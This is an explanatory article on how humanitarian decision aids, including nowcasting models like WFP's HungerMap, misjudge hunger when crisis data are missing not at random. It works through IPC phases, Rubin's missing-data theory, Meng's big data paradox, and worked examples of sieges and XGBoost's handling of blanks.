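# How AI decision aids fail when crisis data are systematically missing

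## Crisis data and the systems that turn them into decisions

Governments and aid agencies rely on estimates to decide where to send food, shelter and rescue teams. Some estimates are based on recent interviews with thousands of households, while others are based on satellite images, market prices, statistical models and the judgement of people who know the area. A decision aid is any system that turns such data into an estimate, forecast, ranking or map that someone uses to allocate help. The places in worst trouble are often those where data are missing, out of date or influenced by an authority.

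A planner mapping acute hunger by country in mid-2026 would usually turn to the *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026), which FAO and WFP, the UN's agencies for agriculture and food aid, publish every year with their partners. It covers 65 countries and territories, but 18 of them, including Ethiopia, have no usable figure for 2025. On a map coloured by the share of people who need urgent help, Ethiopia would be blank, and a hurried reader could mistake the blank for good news. Ethiopia and four other countries or displaced groups that dropped out of the count since the previous edition had together accounted for more than 27 million acutely hungry people in 2024. A separate forecast, reported in The Eastleigh Voice's *Ethiopia excluded from global food crisis report despite ongoing humanitarian food needs* (2026), put the number of Ethiopians in need of urgent food aid by July 2026 at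 15.0 to 15.9 million. FAO and WFP attribute the gaps mainly to difficulty getting permission to collect or share data, a lack of money, and the low priority of data collection. They also warn that their worldwide total fell from 296 million to 266 million mainly because they could count fewer countries.

### From an interview to a phase

Many of the figures on such a map come from household interviews. An enumerator visits or phones a household and asks what its members ate over the past seven days. The answers go into the Food Consumption Score, which records how often the household ate from each of nine food groups and gives more weight to the more nutritious ones. Under the standard cut-offs, a score of 21 or less counts as "poor" and a score above 21 and up to 35 as "borderline". Other questions cover hunger and the ways people cope with it, such as selling livestock or eating seed saved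 for planting.

Data can be lost or distorted before any score is calculated. An authority can refuse the survey team entry. The agency can run short of money and hold fewer interviews. WFP held 800,000 in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before. A household may have fled or own no phone. IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) gives a phone survey the better mark for method only where more than 75% of households have a working phone. Households also report on themselves, so they can misremember, or exaggerate if they think food aid depends on the answer.

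Analysts then turn the scores into a percentage for the whole area, such as the share of households with poor food consumption. Delay is the main risk here. If there is no current survey, the manual lets analysts infer present conditions from a survey that is up to six months old, or up to twelve months old in areas with a single rainy season, but this evidence gets a lower reliability score.

The manual belongs to the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and intergovernmental bodies. The IPC sorts other organisations' evidence onto a five-phase scale and collects no data of its own.

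| Phase | Name | Typical condition of a household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None/Minimal | Meets its food and other essential needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | Eats just enough, but cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | Has gaps in its food, or avoids them only by using up what it lives from |
| 4 | Emergency | Has large gaps, or avoids them only by extreme steps such as selling its land |
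| 5 | Catastrophe/Famine | Has an extreme lack of food even after trying every way of coping |

People in Phase 3 or worse need urgent help. Areas also get a phase. Under what the manual calls the twenty percent rule, an area reaches a phase when at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. An increase from 19% to 20% of people in Phase 3 or worse therefore moves an area from "stress" to "crisis".

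A hypothetical district shows how missing data can put an area on the wrong side of that line. The district has 100,000 people in two zones. Survey teams can reach one zone of 60,000 people, of whom 9,600 (16%) are in Phase 3 or worse. The other 40,000 people live behind a front line, and 18,000 of them (45%) are in Phase 3 or worse. The district total is 27,600 people, or 27.6%, which puts the district in Phase 3. A survey of the reachable zone alone would give 16% and leave the district below the Phase 3 threshold.

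An area is in Famine, the top of the scale, only if at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people die each day from causes other than injury. The IPC requires reliable evidence on all three conditions and a separate review. If the evidence is weaker but still indicates Famine, analysts can classify the area as "Famine Likely". A household can be in Phase 5 in an area that is not in Famine, partly because deaths come some time after hunger. Famine is rare, and according to *The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026), the IPC does most of its work in places that are not near it.

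In each country, a technical working group decides the phase, with members from government, UN agencies, charities and universities. The government hosts and chairs the group where feasible, and a partner organisation co-chairs. The group usually meets for a week to review surveys, prices, rainfall and conflict reports, and to debate which phase each area is in and how many people are in each phase. The survey measures often disagree, so the group has to use judgement rather than a formula. IPC gives the example of Tete in Mozambique in 2016, where 44% of households had a poor Food Consumption Score. On that measure alone, the area would have been in Phase 4. The analysts settled on Phase 3, noting that 13% of households scored poorly even in a normal year, because people there live largely on cereals and vegetables, and that fewer than 10% had turned to emergency ways of coping.

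The manual states that consensus "does not necessarily imply unanimity". The group can agree beforehand to decide by majority, and dissenters can put their view on record. If the dispute is over Phase 4, they can ask for an outside review. The group should also present its results to senior decision-makers before publication, and may reopen the analysis afterwards if the evidence supports that. These procedures could change or delay a figure. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, a statistical study of IPC assessments, reports that one cycle of analysis takes one to three months and that groups meet only two to four times a year, behind closed doors.

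### Decision aids and the decision

Aid has to be bought and shipped months ahead, and a few meetings a year leave long periods uncovered. Every month, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) estimates how many people will need food aid up to eight months later. The United States funds the network, and the dismantling of the US aid agency USAID badly disrupted it in early 2025. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (2026), by FEWS NET's communications lead, Hannah Button, describes the method. Analysts describe the current situation and write down assumptions about what will happen to people's income and sources of food. They then project how households, and then whole areas, will fare, and list events that could upset the forecast, such as a failed rainy season. The results use the IPC's phases. AI supports this work, mostly by cleaning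 data and searching thousands of old reports for links between causes of hunger. People still make the forecast, and they depend on others for their data, some of which they lose if a government stops publishing food prices.

WFP's HungerMap relies much more on models. For regions without daily survey data, an earlier version used a model to estimate the share of people with poor or borderline food consumption, according to WFP's *About HungerMapLIVE*. Such an estimate of present conditions, made where no current measurement exists, is called a nowcast. WFP first built its models from data on 63 countries over 14 years. The inputs included rainfall, vegetation, conflict, market prices, population density and the brightness of lights at night. WFP relaunched the platform in April 2026 for more than 50 countries, UN Geneva reported in *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger*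 (2026). It now combines IPC results, government statistics and the work of over 300 analysts with what WFP calls AI-assisted forecasts of food needs in 16 hunger hotspots. A pilot in four countries predicts food consumption over the next 60 days, according to Curtis, Swanson and Welsh in *AI and Global Food Security*.

Displacement forecasts use registrations of refugees, counts of people who have fled within their own country, and signs of trouble such as fighting or crop failure to estimate how many people have moved or will move, and sometimes where. These inputs can themselves be estimates. For refugees at the end of 2025, FAO and WFP used nowcasts from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Crisis maps use text messages, web forms and social media posts from the public. Volunteers or software sort these reports by type of need and place each one on a map, which rescuers can use to decide where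 to go first. A report appears in the right place only if someone had a working phone and thought it worth sending, and if the volunteer or software identified the location correctly.

A donor, a ministry or an agency makes the final decision on aid. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* puts the food aid that governments and agencies allocate with the help of IPC assessments at more than six billion dollars a year. Officials weigh roads, budgets and security as well as need, and they can wait for another survey or favour another region. Some of these decisions are becoming automatic. Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Fight World Hunger*, describe AI systems that trigger pre-approved aid as soon as a crisis starts. This removes a delay, but it can also remove the last person who might have asked where the numbers came from.

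### Training, labels and testing

A model like the one behind HungerMap is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its developers start from a table of past cases in which each row covers, say, one district in one month. Most columns hold data that can be collected without interviews, such as rainfall, food prices and the number of violent incidents. One column holds the label, which is the share of households with poor or borderline food consumption that a survey found there that month. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the formula until its outputs come close to the labels. The developers can then use the model to estimate the label for a row that has none.

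A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match its training rows almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore test the model on rows they kept out of training, which is called held-out testing. Suppose they train on 400 of their 500 rows, then compare the model's estimates for the other 100 with the labels and find that the two differ by four percentage points on average. If they drew those 100 rows at random, the training rows will include the same districts a month earlier or later, which makes the test easy. Holding back whole districts, or the most recent year, makes the test harder and closer to the way people will use the model.

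Neither test provides direct evidence about districts that no survey team entered. Those districts have no labels, so they cannot be among the 500 rows, and the four-point error applies only to surveyed places.

A label also differs from ground truth, which is a direct and trusted record of what happened. A complete register of deaths would come close to ground truth, but a Food Consumption Score is a household's own account of its meals, and an IPC phase is a working group's judgement. A model trained on IPC phases can at best reproduce what the working group would have decided.

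### Absent, old and shaped data

Data are absent when no usable record exists for a place, a group or a period. Coverage is the share of people or places about which usable data exist for a given period, and in the two-zone district it is 60%. A country can have an overall figure but no separate figure for a group within it. For example, FAO and WFP could show hunger among displaced people separately in only 17 countries. The IPC allows analysts to classify areas that aid workers can barely reach or not reach at all, if a minimum of evidence exists. It accepts that these classifications will be less accurate, and notes that such areas are often the worst affected.

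Data that were accurate when collected can mislead once they are out of date. Suppose a team surveyed the far zone before the front line cut it off, and found 18% in Phase 3 or worse. An analyst who still uses that figure gets 16.8% for the whole district and misses the crisis, even though the survey team made no mistakes.

Data are shaped when someone with a stake in the result has influenced what was recorded. Suppose the authority in the far zone admits a survey team this month but steers it to a garrison town, where 20% of people are in Phase 3 or worse. The estimate for the district is now 17.6%. Every answer in the survey may be honest, because the choice of town was enough to lower the estimate. There can also be pressure to push a figure up, since an agency that uses it to raise money has a reason to prefer a high one.

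Figures of 16%, 16.8% and 17.6% would probably all get the same colour on the planner's map. Missing coverage is visible as long as nobody fills the blank with a model's estimate. People can check the date of an old figure if those who pass it on keep the date attached. A figure that someone has influenced can be complete and up to date, and it may take an independent record to expose it. An authority that does not like what a survey might find can cause any of these defects by steering the survey, delaying the permit until last year's figure is the only one left, or refusing the permit and leaving the area blank.

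## What it means for data to be missing not at random

How much missing data misleads people depends on why the data are missing. If faulty tablets destroy one interview in ten at random, the remaining interviews still give a fair picture of a district. But if the lost interviews came from the hungriest households, the remaining ones will understate hunger, however many there are. The statistician Donald Rubin worked out, in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gap.

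### Rubin's three cases

The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains Rubin's theory, in which every data point has some probability of being missing. The three cases in the chapter's title differ in what that probability depends on. Let Y be the value an analyst wants, such as whether a household is in Phase 3 or worse. Let X be what is recorded for every household, including those that gave no answer, such as its location. Let R be 1 if the survey recorded Y and 0 if Y is missing. P(R = 0 | X, Y) is the probability that Y is missing for a household with given values of X and Y.

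Data are missing completely at random if this probability is the same for every household:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0)

The faulty tablets are an example, as long as they fail equally often everywhere. The survey has fewer interviews and a wider margin of error, but its average is not biased.

Data are missing at random if the probability depends only on what is on record:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0 | X)

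Suppose an agency surveys people by phone, and rural households answer less often because reception is poor. The raw average overrepresents towns. If hungry and well-fed rural households answer equally often, and the agency knows where each household lives, it can correct the average by giving each rural answer more weight.

Data are missing not at random if, among households with the same X, the probability of being missing, P(R = 0 | X, Y), still changes with Y. A household that has sold its phone to buy food is missing from a phone survey because it is hungry. Whole areas can go missing in a similar way. In August 2025 the IPC confirmed Famine in Gaza Governorate. FAO and WFP report that conditions in North Gaza were probably similar or worse, but a lack of data prevented a classification. The besieged Sudanese town of Dilling went unclassified for the same reason, although conditions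 there probably resembled those in Kadugli, which was in Famine.

Rubin showed that an analyst who uses likelihood or Bayesian methods can ignore the process that causes the gaps if the data are missing at random and the quantities that govern the process are "distinct" from the ones under study. Distinct roughly means that knowing how interviews get lost would reveal nothing more about hunger. Methods that judge an estimate by how it would vary over repeated samples need a stricter condition, that the gaps do not depend on the recorded values either. These are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process is always correct, and an analyst who ignores it when they do not hold can get the right answer only by luck.

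Whether data are missing not at random depends on what else is on record, so adding one question to a survey can change the category. For example, a phone survey might cover 1,000 households, half of them displaced and half settled. Half of the displaced households and a tenth of the settled ones are hungry, so the true rate is 30%. Whether or not they are hungry, one in five displaced households answers the phone, compared with four in five settled ones. The agency therefore hears from 100 displaced households, 50 of them hungry, and 400 settled households, 40 of them hungry, which gives a raw average of 18%.

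If the agency has a list of which households are displaced, the data are missing at random. It can give displaced and non-displaced households equal weight and recover the true hunger rate of 30%. Although the households and their phones are the same, the data are missing not at random without the list, because 30% of hungry households answered and 59% of the others did.

The list is not always enough. Suppose many hungry displaced households have sold their phones, so that only 25 of the 250 answer, compared with 75 of the 250 displaced households that are not hungry. The agency still hears from 100 displaced households, but only 25 of them are hungry. Weighting gives an estimated hunger rate of 17.5%, while the true rate is still 30%. The agency would have received the same answers if a quarter of displaced households were hungry and all of them answered equally often. No test on the recorded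 answers can distinguish these two situations. An analyst who assumes that data are missing at random therefore has to defend that assumption with knowledge of how the survey was done and whom it failed to reach.

### Who goes missing

Marshak, Young and Naumova argue in *Data on Humanitarian Crises* (2023) that gaps in crisis data tend to follow marginalisation and vulnerability, or political and economic obstacles to collecting and sharing data. They call this structural missingness. Data scientists often assume that missing data are rare and random, but the three researchers say this is usually wrong in humanitarian work.

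Some data are missing because survey teams go where they can drive, which humanitarian workers used to call tarmac bias. Pastoralists move with their herds and rarely appear in surveys, and governments have adopted counterproductive policies as a result. In Chad, some women spend months in temporary settlements preparing land for planting. A survey team that visits their village misses them, and an aid programme designed around the village then does little for them. Analysts also discard records that are in the wrong format or fall below a quality standard. Few data come from the areas worst affected by famine, so analysts underestimate how severe the famine is.

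Other humanitarian writers describe the same pattern. Murto (2026), in *When people are missing from humanitarian data*, points out that aid workers may treat a disabled person who is absent from the register, the queue and the shelter as "unknown", which is easily confused with unaffected. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2018) warned that many millions of people were missing from baseline data, and that local people often know best who is missing.

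Marshak and colleagues argue from examples in a three-page commentary and do not measure how often missingness depends on need. Marginalisation does not automatically make data missing not at random in Rubin's sense. If a survey reaches some pastoralists and records that they are pastoralists, and a census gives their number, an analyst can weight their answers to match their share of the population. Weighting fails if nobody recorded who was a pastoralist, if the survey reached none of them, or if those it reached were better off than the rest. Marshak and colleagues recommend publishing how complete each dataset is and asking local experts what is missing and why. In Rubin's terms, this adds to the observed information, X, which can let an analyst correct some gaps.

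### The two-zone district

Weighting is impossible if the survey reached nobody in a group, as in the two-zone district, where a front line cuts off 40,000 of the 100,000 people. An analyst who takes the near zone to stand for the whole district would estimate that 16,000 people (16%) need urgent help, when the number is 27,600 (27.6%), and would classify the district in Phase 2 instead of Phase 3.

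Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 people from the near zone and tests it on the other 10,000, chosen at random. The model estimates that 16% of the test group are in Phase 3 or worse, and interviews with the test group also give 16%. Testing on whole villages left out of training would not help if those villages resembled the rest of the near zone. Both tests include only people from the same side of the front line, so neither can detect the error of 11.6 percentage points.

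The households in this district are formally missing at random if the analyst knows which zone each one lives in, because everyone behind the front line is missing, hungry or not. But meeting Rubin's condition helps little here, because there are no interviews from the far zone to give more weight to. Any figure for that zone has to rest on an assumption, and without one the district's hunger rate could be anywhere from 9.6% to 49.6%. A model usually assumes that people in the far zone are like people in the near zone who have similar rainfall and food prices. That assumption is false if the front line itself causes hunger by cutting off markets and aid. Among places with the same rainfall and prices, the hungrier ones are then more likely to be missing, so the data are missing not at random given the model's inputs.

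### What 60,000 records are worth

Sixty thousand interviews in a district of 100,000 people sounds like an excellent survey. Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far such a dataset can be off:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average among recorded people minus the average among everyone. The fraction of people on record is f. The standard deviation σ measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. The remaining term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being recorded and the outcome. It is zero if recorded and unrecorded people have the same average, and negative if people in need are less likely to be on record.

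Meng's formula follows from a few lines of algebra. Let R be 1 for each recorded person and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 for each person in Phase 3 or worse and 0 for everyone else. The average of R is f, so the average of Y among recorded people is the average of R × Y divided by f. Subtracting the average of Y across everyone leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, or ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula.

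In the two-zone district f is 0.6, so the middle term is √(0.4/0.6), or about 0.816. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.276, σ is √(0.276 × 0.724), or about 0.447. The error is 0.16 − 0.276 = −0.116. The correlation is therefore −0.116 / (0.816 × 0.447), or about −0.32.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would give an equally large error on average. For a large population it is close to f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For the district this is 1.5/0.101, or about 15, so the 60,000 records are about as accurate as a random sample of 15 people from both zones. But the near zone's estimate comes out too low every time, whereas a random sample of 15 is as likely to come out too high as too low, and a second sample would help. Nobody can draw that random sample, because on average six of the 15 people would live behind the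 front line.

Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. An analyst who treated the 60,000 people as a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of 15.7% to 16.3%, far from the true figure of 27.6%. In a country of ten million people with the same two-zone pattern, the six million records would still be only about as informative as a random sample of 15 people, but the calculated margin of error would shrink to 0.03 percentage points either side of 16%. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of passively collected data on social systems, also finds that quantity does little to make up for poor quality.

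A correlation of −0.32 is very large. Random sampling keeps ρ at around 1/√N, where N is the population size, or about 0.003 in the district. Meng estimated a correlation of only −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a large election survey. Even that correlation would make 2.3 million self-reported answers, from 1% of eligible voters, only about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400 voters.

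Meng could calculate the correlation because the election revealed the true vote. The survey alone could not have provided it, since everyone in a sample has R = 1 and there is nobody with R = 0 to compare them with. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applied the formula to a large COVID-19 survey and also needed outside benchmark data. Meng suggests borrowing a plausible range for ρ from similar datasets, such as those from past elections. For hunger, the nearest equivalent would be data from formerly closed areas that survey teams later entered, but hunger there may have changed by the time they arrived.

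The formula assumes that the recorded values are true, so it accounts for the error when an authority steers a survey team to a garrison town, but not when households misreport their meals. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of large COVID-19 surveys, objects that the formula leaves out every source of survey error except biased sampling. The reply also defends using biased surveys to follow trends. A survey that is always about ten points too low can still show rises and falls correctly.

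This defence depends on the bias staying the same, but in a crisis the bias often changes as access changes. Suppose teams reached both zones of the district last year and found 27.6% in Phase 3 or worse. This year the front line cuts off one zone, and teams find 16% in the other. The measured rate has fallen by 11.6 points even though nobody is eating better.

### The fall from 296 to 266 million

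Something similar happened to the world's main count of acute hunger between 2024 and 2025. In the figures below, which are from FAO and WFP, "people analysed" means everyone in the populations the assessments covered, hungry or not.

| Year | Countries and territories counted | People analysed (millions) | People in Phase 3 or worse, or equivalent (millions) | Share of people analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
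| 2022 | 58 | 1,134 | 257.8 | 22.7% |
| 2023 | 59 | 1,313 | 281.6 | 21.4% |
| 2024 | 53 | 1,304 | 295.8 | 22.7% |
| 2025 | 47 | 1,162 | 265.7 | 22.9% |

The count fell by 30 million in 2025, while the share rose slightly. Five populations that accounted for more than 27 million people in the 2024 count no longer had data: those of Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, and the Republic of the Congo, and displaced people in Algeria and Ecuador. Timor-Leste and the resident population of Togo also left the count because they had not asked for emergency aid and no longer qualified for the report. Sri Lanka joined after a cyclone, bringing the number of places covered to 47.

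FAO and WFP also list the changes in 30 countries and territories where the two years are comparable. The decreases total about 14.5 million people and the increases about 11.9 million, a net fall of under three million. Bangladesh alone accounts for 7.6 million of the decreases, and in the other places combined the number of people in need rose by about five million. If the five lost places had stayed at their 2024 level, the 2025 total would have been about 293 million.

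The press release for the report, UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026), repeats the publishers' warning about the fall, but later coverage can repeat the number without the warning. In October, allAfrica's *Acute Hunger Doubles to 266 Million As Humanitarian Food Aid Falls 59%* (2026) opened with the figure of 266 million people in 47 countries and territories, without mentioning that there had been 53 countries and territories the year before.

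Changes in coverage can also raise the count. The previous edition, *GRFC 2025* (2025), reported an increase of 13.7 million people between 2023 and 2024. Changes in coverage and methods accounted for 9.7 million of that increase, and comparable places for only four million. The number of countries fell that year, but assessments covered more people in some of them. A count of countries doesn't show such changes, because each country counts as one however much of its population is assessed. The 2025 figures cover 21% of Pakistan's population and 8% of Tanzania's.

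Missing places can also distort the share of analysed people who are in need, even though they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. The share held steady in 2025 partly because the lost places were not unusual when last measured. The analysed population shrank by about 140 million. If nearly all of those people lived in the five lost places, about 19% of them had been in need in 2024, which is not far from the average. If 45% of them had been in need, as in the far zone of the district, removing them would have lowered the share from 22.7% to about 20%.

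It is therefore unclear whether the 2025 data were missing not at random. The five places were not markedly hungrier than the rest in 2024. Some reasons for the gaps, such as a lack of money for surveys in the Republic of the Congo, may be unrelated to how hungry people were. Others, such as an authority's refusal to permit data collection or sharing, could depend on it. Settling the question would require the missing 2025 data on hunger in those places.

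FAO and WFP name four further biases that can distort the ten-year trend. Assessments take place at different times of year, so one may fall before the harvest and the next after it. Countries use different methods to decide who is acutely hungry. Population figures are inconsistent, which changes both the counts and the shares. Some figures cover a whole country and others only part of one. The report's partners are working on a method to correct for these problems.

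### What a model would learn from the count

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the yearly total from conflict, food prices and aid spending. In 2025, violence against civilians reached its highest level in five years, aid for food crises fell back to its 2016–2017 level, and the total dropped by 30 million. Training on that year would push the model towards wrongly treating more violence and less aid as signs of less hunger, though the other nine years of data might outweigh it.

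Testing might not correct this. If the developer trained on the years up to 2024 and held back 2025, a model that correctly expected little change in hunger across the original places would predict about 293 million, which the test would score as 27 million too high. A model that had learned that the number of countries in the data was shrinking could predict 266 million and score almost perfectly. A planner could easily mistake this good model of the published statistic for a good model of hunger.

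A model with one row per country avoids the misleading total, but its developer still has to decide how to handle the blanks. If the software reads a blank as zero, Ethiopia's hunger appears to fall to zero within a year. If the developer deletes the incomplete rows, the model learns only from places that still produce data. Restricting the series to the 33 countries that appear in all ten editions of the report would remove the false drop caused by countries leaving the count, but it would also exclude every country that has lost its data.

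## Predicting hunger where nobody could be surveyed

A nowcast can estimate hunger in a district that no survey team has entered. Its developers train a model on surveyed districts to relate rainfall, food prices and conflict to measured hunger, then apply it to unsurveyed districts.

The model that WFP described for HungerMap in 2022 used twelve inputs to estimate the share of people in each region with poor or borderline food consumption. Eight of them described rainfall, vegetation, prices or the national economy. The other four were population density, the country's level of undernourishment, the recent change in deaths from attacks on civilians, and the result of the last survey in the region, if there was one.

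### What a siege does to the estimate

A nowcast depends on two assumptions. One is that the inputs are related to hunger in the same way in surveyed and unsurveyed places. The other, which statisticians call overlap, is that the surveyed places include some with inputs like those of the unsurveyed ones. Let X be a place's inputs and Y its share of hungry people, and let R be 1 if it has a survey and 0 if it does not. The assumptions are then:

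E(Y | X, R = 1) = E(Y | X, R = 0)

P(R = 1 | X) > 0 for every X found in an unsurveyed place

The first line means that surveyed and unsurveyed places with the same inputs have the same average hunger. This holds if the data are missing at random given the model's inputs.

A siege can break both assumptions, as the two-zone district shows. Suppose a developer trains a model on other districts, where food prices rose by at most 60%. The share of people in Phase 3 or worse was 16% where prices rose by 30%, and 22% where they rose by 60%. In the near zone, prices have risen by 30%, and the model's estimate of 16% is correct. Behind the front line, prices have risen by 150%, and the true share is 45%.

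Nobody can collect prices in the far zone, so the developer needs a substitute. WFP's model used the national average if nobody monitored a market in the area. *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2024) filled gaps with prices from the closest market that had data. If the developer uses the near zone's prices, the model's estimate for the far zone is also 16%, and the siege has no effect on that estimate.

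If a trader manages to phone in the true price, the usual type of model, described below, will treat the 150% rise like the largest rise in its training data, because it cannot extend a trend beyond those data. Its estimate for the far zone is then 22%, which brings the estimate for the whole district to 18.4%, still below the Phase 3 threshold.

More training data would reduce the error but not eliminate it. Suppose the developer adds districts where prices also rose by 150% and 35% of people were in Phase 3 or worse. The estimate for the original district as a whole is now 23.6%, which is enough for Phase 3. It still misses 4,000 of the 18,000 people in need behind the front line, because people in the added districts could leave to find work, sell animals or receive aid, and people under siege cannot.

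Something similar happened in the Ethiopian region of Tigray, where war broke out in November 2020. Busker and colleagues trained models on data from Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia for 2009–2019 and tested them on 2019–2022. The violence was clearly visible in the models' conflict data three months before the food crisis appeared in FEWS NET's classifications, but the models badly underestimated hunger there. The researchers suggest that the models had no example of that size to learn from, since the war was the largest conflict in the data. Some of the large attacks in the data, such as the Mogadishu bombings of October 2017, had been followed by a fall in food insecurity. Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving the accuracy of food security predictions by integrating conflict data* that Tigray was also under a blockade that kept out food aid.

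Adding conflict data does not solve this problem. Bertetti and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of predictions for Africa by only 1.5%. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) found that counts of conflict events were among the inputs with the least weight in its models' predictions. Yet the study also estimated that an unusually violent month raised the probability of a food crisis three months later by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict dataset. Because most places in the data are not under siege, an input can matter a great deal in a few places and still do little for average accuracy.

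The way developers encode conflict can also hide a siege. WFP's model used the number of civilians killed in the past three months minus the number killed in the three months before that. If a siege kills 50 people in every three-month period, this input is zero, as it would be in a peaceful district.

### When a blank becomes a signal

Both WFP and Busker and colleagues used boosted trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether food prices rose by more than 25%. Each route through the questions ends in a number. In boosting, a computer builds a small tree, measures how far its estimates are from the labels, and builds the next tree to reduce the remaining error. The final estimate is the sum of all the trees' contributions. Busker and colleagues used 400 trees with up to four questions on each route, and applied only 1% of each tree's correction.

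If a district has no price data, there is no answer to a question about prices. XGBoost, the software both teams used, handles this during training. At each question, it tries sending all the rows with a blank down the "yes" branch, then all of them down the "no" branch. The branch that brings the estimates closer to the labels becomes the default for blanks. If the training data had no blanks in that column, XGBoost uses a fixed rule.

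Suppose the training data have 1,000 rows, each covering one district in one month:

| Price data | Rows | Rows in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of more than 25% | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Smaller rise, or none | 700 | 105 (15%) |
| Blank, because fighting closed the market | 100 | 70 (70%) |

The rows with blanks resemble those with large price rises, so they go to the "yes" branch by default. That branch now holds 300 rows, of which 190 (63%) are in crisis. This default is useful as long as blanks continue to mean that fighting has closed a market.

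Suppose a budget cut ends price collection in 200 calm districts, 30 of which are in crisis. A model that uses only this one question would give each of the 200 districts a 63% chance of being in crisis. If the agency sends an alert whenever the chance is above 50%, it will send 200 alerts, 170 of them false. This change in why data are missing is called missingness shift, and it can happen even if rainfall, prices and hunger are related exactly as before.

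The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the 100 blanks in the training data came from mostly safe districts where nobody bothered to collect prices, and only ten were in crisis. The model then sends blanks down the "no" branch by default, where 14% of rows are in crisis. If prices in a town rise by 40%, the model puts the town's chance of crisis at 60%. If a siege then stops the price reports, the estimate falls to 14%.

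Real data stop for different reasons. Maize prices were an important input for Busker and colleagues, but none were available for Kenya after 2020, midway through their test period. They partly blame missing data for their weak results in Kenya and Ethiopia. The US aid cuts that disrupted FEWS NET also damaged the IPC's ability to gather data, according to Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* A model trained before the cuts could not have learned what the resulting gaps meant.

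Developers can fill in blanks before training, but doing so also requires an assumption. Machefer and colleagues set missing entries in their yearly displacement data to zero, so a country without a count looks the same as a country where nobody is displaced. They left some other blanks in place and used models that accept missing values. Those models did about as well as models trained only on complete rows, which is encouraging for ordinary gaps. However, the researchers excluded rows missing more than 20% of the inputs, and their data end in May 2024, before the US cuts.

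### What the tests held back

WFP trained its 2022 model on data up to the end of May 2021 and tested it on June and July. Its estimates differed from the survey results by seven percentage points on average and accounted for 81% of the variation in those results (R² = 0.81). Without the previous survey result as an input, the average error was nine points and R² was 0.74.

The simplest alternative is to assume that nothing has changed since the last survey. WFP's nearest equivalent was a model whose only input was the previous survey result. It had an average error of 15 points and an R² of 0.51, so the other inputs clearly helped. But the previous result could be old, because in regions with continuous phone surveys, WFP used only results from before those surveys began, to imitate a place without them. The comparison is fair for a region that has gone years without a survey, but of little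 use for one surveyed last month.

Much of the model's score came from differences between poorer and richer countries. A model using only national income per person and undernourishment reached an R² of 0.66. Both are yearly figures that are the same for every region of a country, so this model could not have distinguished a besieged region from the rest of its country.

WFP split the training and test data by date, so the same regions could appear in both. It also compared the model's estimates for August and September 2021 with phone surveys in 15 countries. About 44% of the estimates were within five points of the survey result. WFP treats a share above 40% as very high. In 7.7% of cases, the model missed a very high level of hunger that the survey found, and in 2.1% it reported one that the survey did not find. All these comparisons came from places where WFP could hold interviews.

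Kopp, Ishida and colleagues tested something closer to the real task in *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring with spatio-temporal additive Gaussian process*, published in August 2026. They used weekly food consumption data from Nigeria and Chad from October 2022 to December 2023, removed whole regions from training, and estimated hunger there for the entire period. They randomly divided Chad's regions into six test groups. For Nigeria they used five groups, each with states from different parts of the country, so a held-out state usually had surveyed states nearby. They always kept some states in training, including the capital and geographically isolated areas, because they thought testing on them would be unrepresentative.

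The model, a Gaussian process, estimates a region's hunger partly from nearby regions and weeks. The spatial correlation between two regions is exp(−d/ρ), where d is the distance between them and ρ sets how quickly the correlation fades. For Nigeria ρ was 300 kilometres, so regions 300 kilometres apart have a correlation of 0.37 and those 20 kilometres apart have a correlation of 0.94. This is sensible if hunger changes gradually with distance, but places 20 kilometres apart can have very different levels of hunger if a front line separates them.

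The average error was 4.2 points in Nigeria and 4.7 in Chad. Kopp and colleagues did not compare this with a no-change forecast, which would have needed an earlier survey that the held-out regions lacked. They did test a version of the model that used only location and time, which is close to guessing from neighbouring regions. Its error in Nigeria was 6.9 points, so data on vegetation, prices and conflict helped there. In Chad its error was 4.6 points, slightly lower than the full model's.

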